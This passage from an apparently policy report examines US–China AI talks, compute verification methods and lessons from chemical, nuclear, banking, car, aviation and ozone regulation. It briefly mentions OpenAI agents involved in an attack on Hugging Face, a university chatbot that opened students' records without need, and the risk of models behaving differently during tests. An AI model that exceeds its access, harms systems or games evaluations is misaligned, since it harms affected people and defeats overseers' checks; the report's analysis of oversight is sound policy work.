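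Lifting the controls would not obviously produce trust, however. A Chinese developer with more chips would be closer to the leaders, and in every model in which a race gets tighter, developers are more tempted to cut corners. The United States could instead offer to relax particular controls in exchange for inspections. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep the controls out of the negotiations and limit the talks to exchanging technical practices. That would be easier to agree on, but both sides would still be racing.

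### What governments have agreed and proposed

At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the channel (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government explained which incidents would count or what one side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

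Earlier US–China hotlines give little reason for confidence in one for AI incidents. China did not answer American calls after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. One existing military line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and OpenAI's agents could have done a lot in that time during the attack on Hugging Face. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, think a channel lasts longer if the same officials meet regularly on a narrow subject. Their model is a US–China agreement on military encounters at sea.

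Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said the two leaders "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

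Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models before release, which he described in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is more relevant to common rules. Two governments can't easily compare their companies' compliance until they test for the same things. Even finding the right officials may be hard. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies with a role in frontier AI, none of them clearly responsible for testing models, and describes similarly unclear responsibilities in China.

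On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to start because America and China both belong to it, but it works by consensus and can't penalise a member.

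Sam Altman has suggested a US-led international forum that would certify AI models. If governments let only certified models onto their markets, foreign developers would have a reason to join. But China is unlikely to let a US-led body judge its companies, which are the ones the forum most needs to include.

### China's own tests before release

Chinese developers already face government checks that American ones don't. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard required models to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set they should answer.

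The Chinese rules are mainly meant to control what the public reads. The material they forbid includes incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, whereas California's SB 53 is about catastrophes. A model that refuses every forbidden political question may still be very good at hacking. The Chinese rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover internal use, where Amodei's proposals would have most of their effect.

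Still, the system shows that the Chinese government can make its developers wait for approval. If the government became worried about losing control of AI, it could add tests for dangerous abilities to a procedure that companies already follow.

### Checking compliance between states

Within a country, an agency can block a model and a court can enforce the block. Nobody has that power over the United States or China, and each can veto any UN Security Council action against it. Each government would have to bind its own companies, and would keep doing so only as long as it could see the other doing the same. If one side cheated, the penalty would be that the other started racing again.

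That threat works only if each side notices a breach in time. The leader has longer to notice. If America were 93 days ahead and took 60 days to discover that Chinese developers had stopped pacing, it would still be ahead. China would have no lead to protect it if America cheated, so it has reason to demand stricter inspections than America needs.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the US–China talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and asks national AI institutes to develop the verification technology together. Most verification proposals start with computing hardware because chips are relatively easy to count.

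One approach is to track where the chips are. A chip could answer a coded signal from a trusted server, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from that server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It could appear farther away than it is, but not closer. Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to Tang. Location doesn't reveal who is using a chip, which is why the November rule also calls for the names of end users. American tracking would also miss the chips that China makes for itself.

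Governments could look for large data centres by satellite or by their electricity use. They would find the biggest ones but miss some dangerous projects. With cooling, 25,000 processors might draw about 35 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres.

Inspectors need closer access to learn what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run and check that the results match the snapshots. The method works only if inspectors know about all the chips, because a company could do forbidden training on undeclared ones. It was also designed for large training runs and would need changes to catch a developer that used a finished model to automate its research.

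For any such inspection of Chinese data centres, the United States would have to give Chinese inspectors the same access to American ones, which hold the model weights that Anthropic delayed its own training to protect.

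## Lessons from other industries with common safety rules

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, banks, car makers and aircraft manufacturers have all had to meet the same safety rules as their competitors. Sometimes the companies enforced the rules themselves and sometimes a government agency did, though several agencies handed much of the checking back to the companies. Their experience gives a rough idea of what an enforcer of AI safety rules would need, although no other industry closely resembles AI development.

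### Chemicals: a code with no penalty

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. A careful company therefore had good reason to fear that a careless rival's accident would damage its own reputation.

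The main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes but had never done so, and antitrust law limited what other penalties it could use.

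*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identified collective action problems in the programme while it was still new. King and Lenox then measured whether the programme worked. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members across 3,606 facilities over ten years. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted the facility as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

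Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they did not catch up. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference between members and non-members in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. So there is good evidence that the programme did not make members improve faster, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully.

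King and Lenox suggest that membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones, because both had adopted the same code. A careless company could then benefit from the programme's reputation without much effort. The White House Accord carries a similar risk, because six companies have signed the same four promises and each company's auditors report to its own board.

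The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The law that made companies publish their emissions may have contributed more than the code did, though King and Lenox did not test that.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling judged Responsible Care more favourably in its 2011 report, and credited its success to executives who pressured laggards at industry meetings. The emissions data are better evidence, at least for the 1990s. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and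 that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals, with a regulator behind them

American nuclear utilities also feared one another's accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation but stopped the industry from expanding for more than three decades. Nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

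Electric utilities had an advantage over AI developers. Most of them sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but a bad inspection can still lead to serious consequences:

1. About 20 inspectors spend two weeks at a plant. Some are permanent staff and others are on loan from other utilities. When the National Commission described the system, they visited every site once every two years.
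2. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Its president reads out every plant's grade at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, and anyone whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot.
3. The utilities' mutual insurer sees the grades and charges well-rated plants less. Regulations require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear insurance*. A utility that left INPO would risk losing this cover.
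4. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO makes sure that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds out. The regulator can shut the plant down.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including staff who slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and in 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to close. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Expert inspectors and a regulator with the power to close the plant succeeded together, but they took more than two years, which would be far too slow for AI.

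Inspection on this scale takes far more people than the six METR has inside Anthropic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes INPO's own account of its work, lists INPO's budget as about $110 million and its staff as about 375, including people on loan. In 2025 INPO expected to borrow another 650 people from the industry for short assignments.

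American plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also credits the regulator, the utilities' own safety culture and a greater focus on the most important risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too gently and that its funding creates a conflict of interest. The public cannot judge, because INPO keeps its grades confidential.

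Offshore oil companies had no equivalent of INPO before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations, but it also lobbied against stricter rules. People in the industry told the National Commission that the institute's standards had fallen so low that almost any company could meet them. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, where many of the same companies operated under stricter rules. Differences in working conditions may explain part of this gap, but these companies are unlikely to have cared less about safety in America.

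*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said any oil industry version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) should supplement strong federal regulation. The same applies to AI. The Frontier Model Forum could do some of INPO's work, but it has no regulator behind it that can close a laboratory.

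### Banking: companies that measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its owners would lose before its depositors and other lenders lost anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but banks consider it expensive. In the 1980s, American and British banks complained that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because Japan's rules required less capital.

The 1988 Basel accord was an attempt to end this competition. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the leading economies, wanted to make banks safer and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality". The accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A €100 company loan counted in full and required €8 of capital, while a €100 mortgage counted at half its value and required €4. The accord was not a treaty, but UNCTAD noted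 that by 1999 it had spread well beyond the countries that wrote it.

These categories were crude, because a loan to a strong company needed as much capital as one to a weak company. From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models, if a supervisor had approved the models. A bank that reported less risk needed less capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how honestly German banks estimated risk when their estimates affected how much capital they had to hold. Supervisors approved the banks' models gradually, one group of loans at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same company in the same year and both estimate its chance of default, but only one bank's estimate would affect its required capital. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected required capital. The banks charged similar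 or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was greater than they reported.

If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The underreporting was worst where banks had the most to gain from it. Only the largest banks could afford the new system, so the reform gave them an advantage, even though the rules were meant to let banks compete on equal terms. They expanded their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old system.

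Supervisors would have had trouble proving that anyone had lied. A bank's estimate of an existing loan's risk hardly changed when the loan moved to the new system, but the errors were larger in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Amodei's first principle would have AI developers assess the risks of their own models, and they would have the same incentive.

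In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks could reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must eventually be at least 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. An AI agency could do something similar by requiring certain safeguards above a simple threshold, regardless of the developer's own assessment.

Amodei modeled embedded evaluators on the examiners who work permanently inside the largest American banks. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left the losing portfolio out of some of its regular reports to the examiners. The bank had also adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the portfolio's reported risk. Six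 evaluators at Anthropic may see a larger share of its work than the 65 examiners saw at JPMorgan, which is a much larger company. But the examiners had legal powers that METR lacks and still missed the problem, largely because they depended on the bank's reports.

An evaluator who works inside a company for years may also adopt its staff's point of view. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit. Rotating examiners between companies reduces the risk, but each new examiner has to learn how the company works.

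Voluntary supervision of banks worked even less well. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a programme they could refuse to join. The commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after the collapse of Bear Stearns.

### Volkswagen: a product that recognised the test

Car makers cannot sell a new model in the United States until the government has certified its emissions, so the regulator already has the kind of blocking power that Amodei wants for AI. In the 2000s Volkswagen wanted to compete with Toyota's hybrids by selling Americans diesel cars that were economical, clean and fun to drive. Its engineers could not meet the strict US limit on nitrogen oxides at an acceptable cost, so they wrote software to cheat on the emissions test.

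Volkswagen equipped about 11 million cars worldwide with software that monitored the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and other signs that the car was on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the full emission controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. American regulators certified Volkswagen's diesels for six years without noticing.

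Outsiders exposed the cheating by using a different test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators said they would not certify its next diesels. Fines, repairs and compensation totalled more than $30 billion.

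Seven truck-engine makers had settled a similar case in 1998, agreeing to pay $83 million in penalties over engines that ran cleaner in tests than on motorways. Cheating can evidently spread through an industry when it gives an advantage, and a modest penalty may not deter the next company.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions by testing cars on the road, and European regulators added road tests in 2017. The equivalent for AI would be reviewing records of a model's real work. This review matters more for AI because a model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their cheat deliberately. It would also need the developer's cooperation if the model is used only internally, because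 outside researchers can't hire or borrow such a model as the West Virginia researchers could with cars.

### Boeing's 737 MAX: checking by the manufacturer's own staff

In 2011 Boeing was about to lose a large order from American Airlines to Airbus, which had announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing answered with the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design that it could deliver sooner than a new aircraft. Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who flew the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training.

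The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. This is common in aviation, because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the government cannot hire enough experts. But these employees depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

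New software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash.

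The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing far more than the $244 million criminal penalty it agreed to pay in 2021. The FAA already had the power to ground the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing for the information it needed to use that power. An AI agency that can block a training run would have the same problem if it learned about the run mainly from the developer's staff.

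The US Navy separates these roles more strictly. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy made one group responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, a second for approving its design and a third for checking that everyone follows the safety rules. It has not lost a submarine certified under this system. An AI developer could separate the same roles internally, but if all three groups answered to a chief executive who was racing competitors, an outside regulator would still need to hear from the safety group directly.

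### The Montreal Protocol: making outsiders want to join

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most sprays in 1978, while much of Europe kept using them. American producers worried that Washington would restrict them further while foreign rivals faced no such restrictions, so in 1986 their lobby group began supporting international limits. The largest producer, DuPont, also hoped to profit from substitutes. Its support was partly self-interested, as critics suspect Anthropic's support for pacing is, but the resulting treaty was still good.

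In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to cut production of CFCs and to stop trading them with countries that did not join. Members later also stopped importing products that contained CFCs from those countries.

Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out of a treaty and using CFCs freely, but would lose 30 if every other country refused to trade with it. If the loss is proportional to the members' share of world trade, joining is in the country's own interest once members account for more than a third of that trade, even if it would have preferred to let others do the work.

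Members also gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay for the poorer countries' transition. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so it is difficult to say how much the threat mattered and how much the money did. Every country has now joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

Joining the Montreal Protocol did not stop all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action. The scientists detected the breach from air samples collected far away, but a hidden AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

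Access to chips is the closest thing AI has to the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, but the United States uses it differently. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and lifted the restrictions when they joined. American chip controls apply to China whatever safety rules it adopts, so they may slow Chinese developers but give Beijing no reason to accept common rules.

### Comparing the cases

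| Case | What companies feared from rivals | Who checked | Penalty | Who was covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | An accident that would disgrace everyone | Each company itself | Expulsion, never used | Members of the trade association | Members improved no faster than others |
| INPO | An accident that would close the industry | Borrowed and permanent inspectors, backed by a regulator | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, closure by the regulator | All US nuclear utilities | Much better safety, with several causes |
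| Basel II in Germany | Cheaper loans from banks with less capital | The banks' own models, which supervisors approved | More capital for banks that reported more risk | All banks, but only large ones used their own models | Banks underreported risk |
| Volkswagen | Clean, economical hybrids | Regulators, with a predictable test | Refusal to certify, and fines | Everyone who sold cars in the US | Six years of undetected cheating |
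| Boeing 737 MAX | A more efficient Airbus | Mostly Boeing's own staff, for the FAA | Grounding | All makers of airliners | 346 deaths before the grounding |
| Montreal Protocol | Producers in countries with weaker rules | Governments and atmospheric scientists | Trade bans on non-members | Eventually every country | About 99% of the chemicals phased out |

Sanctions and outside checks seem to matter most in these cases. But in most of them several things changed at once, and anyone who picks cases after knowing how they ended can find support for almost any theory. In 2011, for example, the National Commission praised the FAA's use of Boeing's engineers as a good way to share expertise, an example it probably would not have chosen after the 737 MAX was grounded in 2019.

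The evidence from German banks is the strongest because Behn and colleagues could compare estimates for the same borrower under two sets of rules. King and Lenox had a reasonable comparison group in the non-members. There is no similar comparison to show how American nuclear power would have fared without INPO, or the ozone layer without trade measures.

### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these industries did. The Basel Committee took five years to agree on its second accord. If an AI agency inspected each developer every two years, as INPO did with nuclear plants, a developer could build 8 to 12 generations of models between visits, each helping to build the next, even with Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes letting a body like FINRA make minor changes to its rules immediately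 and letting a government agency reverse them afterwards. That would help with outdated tests, but not with a dispute over whether to halt a training run.

The industry is also very small. Thomas expects such a body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 brokerage firms in FINRA. A regulator can watch a dozen companies closely, but each is powerful enough to lobby it hard. INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other companies would also be hard to copy. An engineer from Anthropic who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn research secrets worth billions of dollars, whereas nuclear utilities had little to lose by showing one another how they ran their plants.

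Most of these safety systems were created or tightened after a disaster, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it. Insurance also would not provide the leverage it gives INPO, because a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to worry about paying for the damage. Thomas points out that even in nuclear power, private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

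Three Mile Island shows that an industry can change after an accident that does relatively little harm, so the break-in at Hugging Face might be enough to change the AI industry. Companies could also learn from events that harm nobody. INPO's members send it a first report of the most urgent events within six working days, and its most important recommendations are mandatory for every plant. The AI industry has no comparable system. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes her audit of a university chatbot that had opened students' personal records without needing them. Engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, and she finds that most organisations she audits have no records of such near misses.

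AI also lacks an agreed test of whether a model is safe to train or release. The researchers who drove the Volkswagens knew the legal limit in grams per mile, and bank supervisors could eventually compare predicted defaults with actual ones. An AI agency would have to rely much more on judgement, which would make it easier for companies to dispute its decisions and for officials to favour some companies over others.
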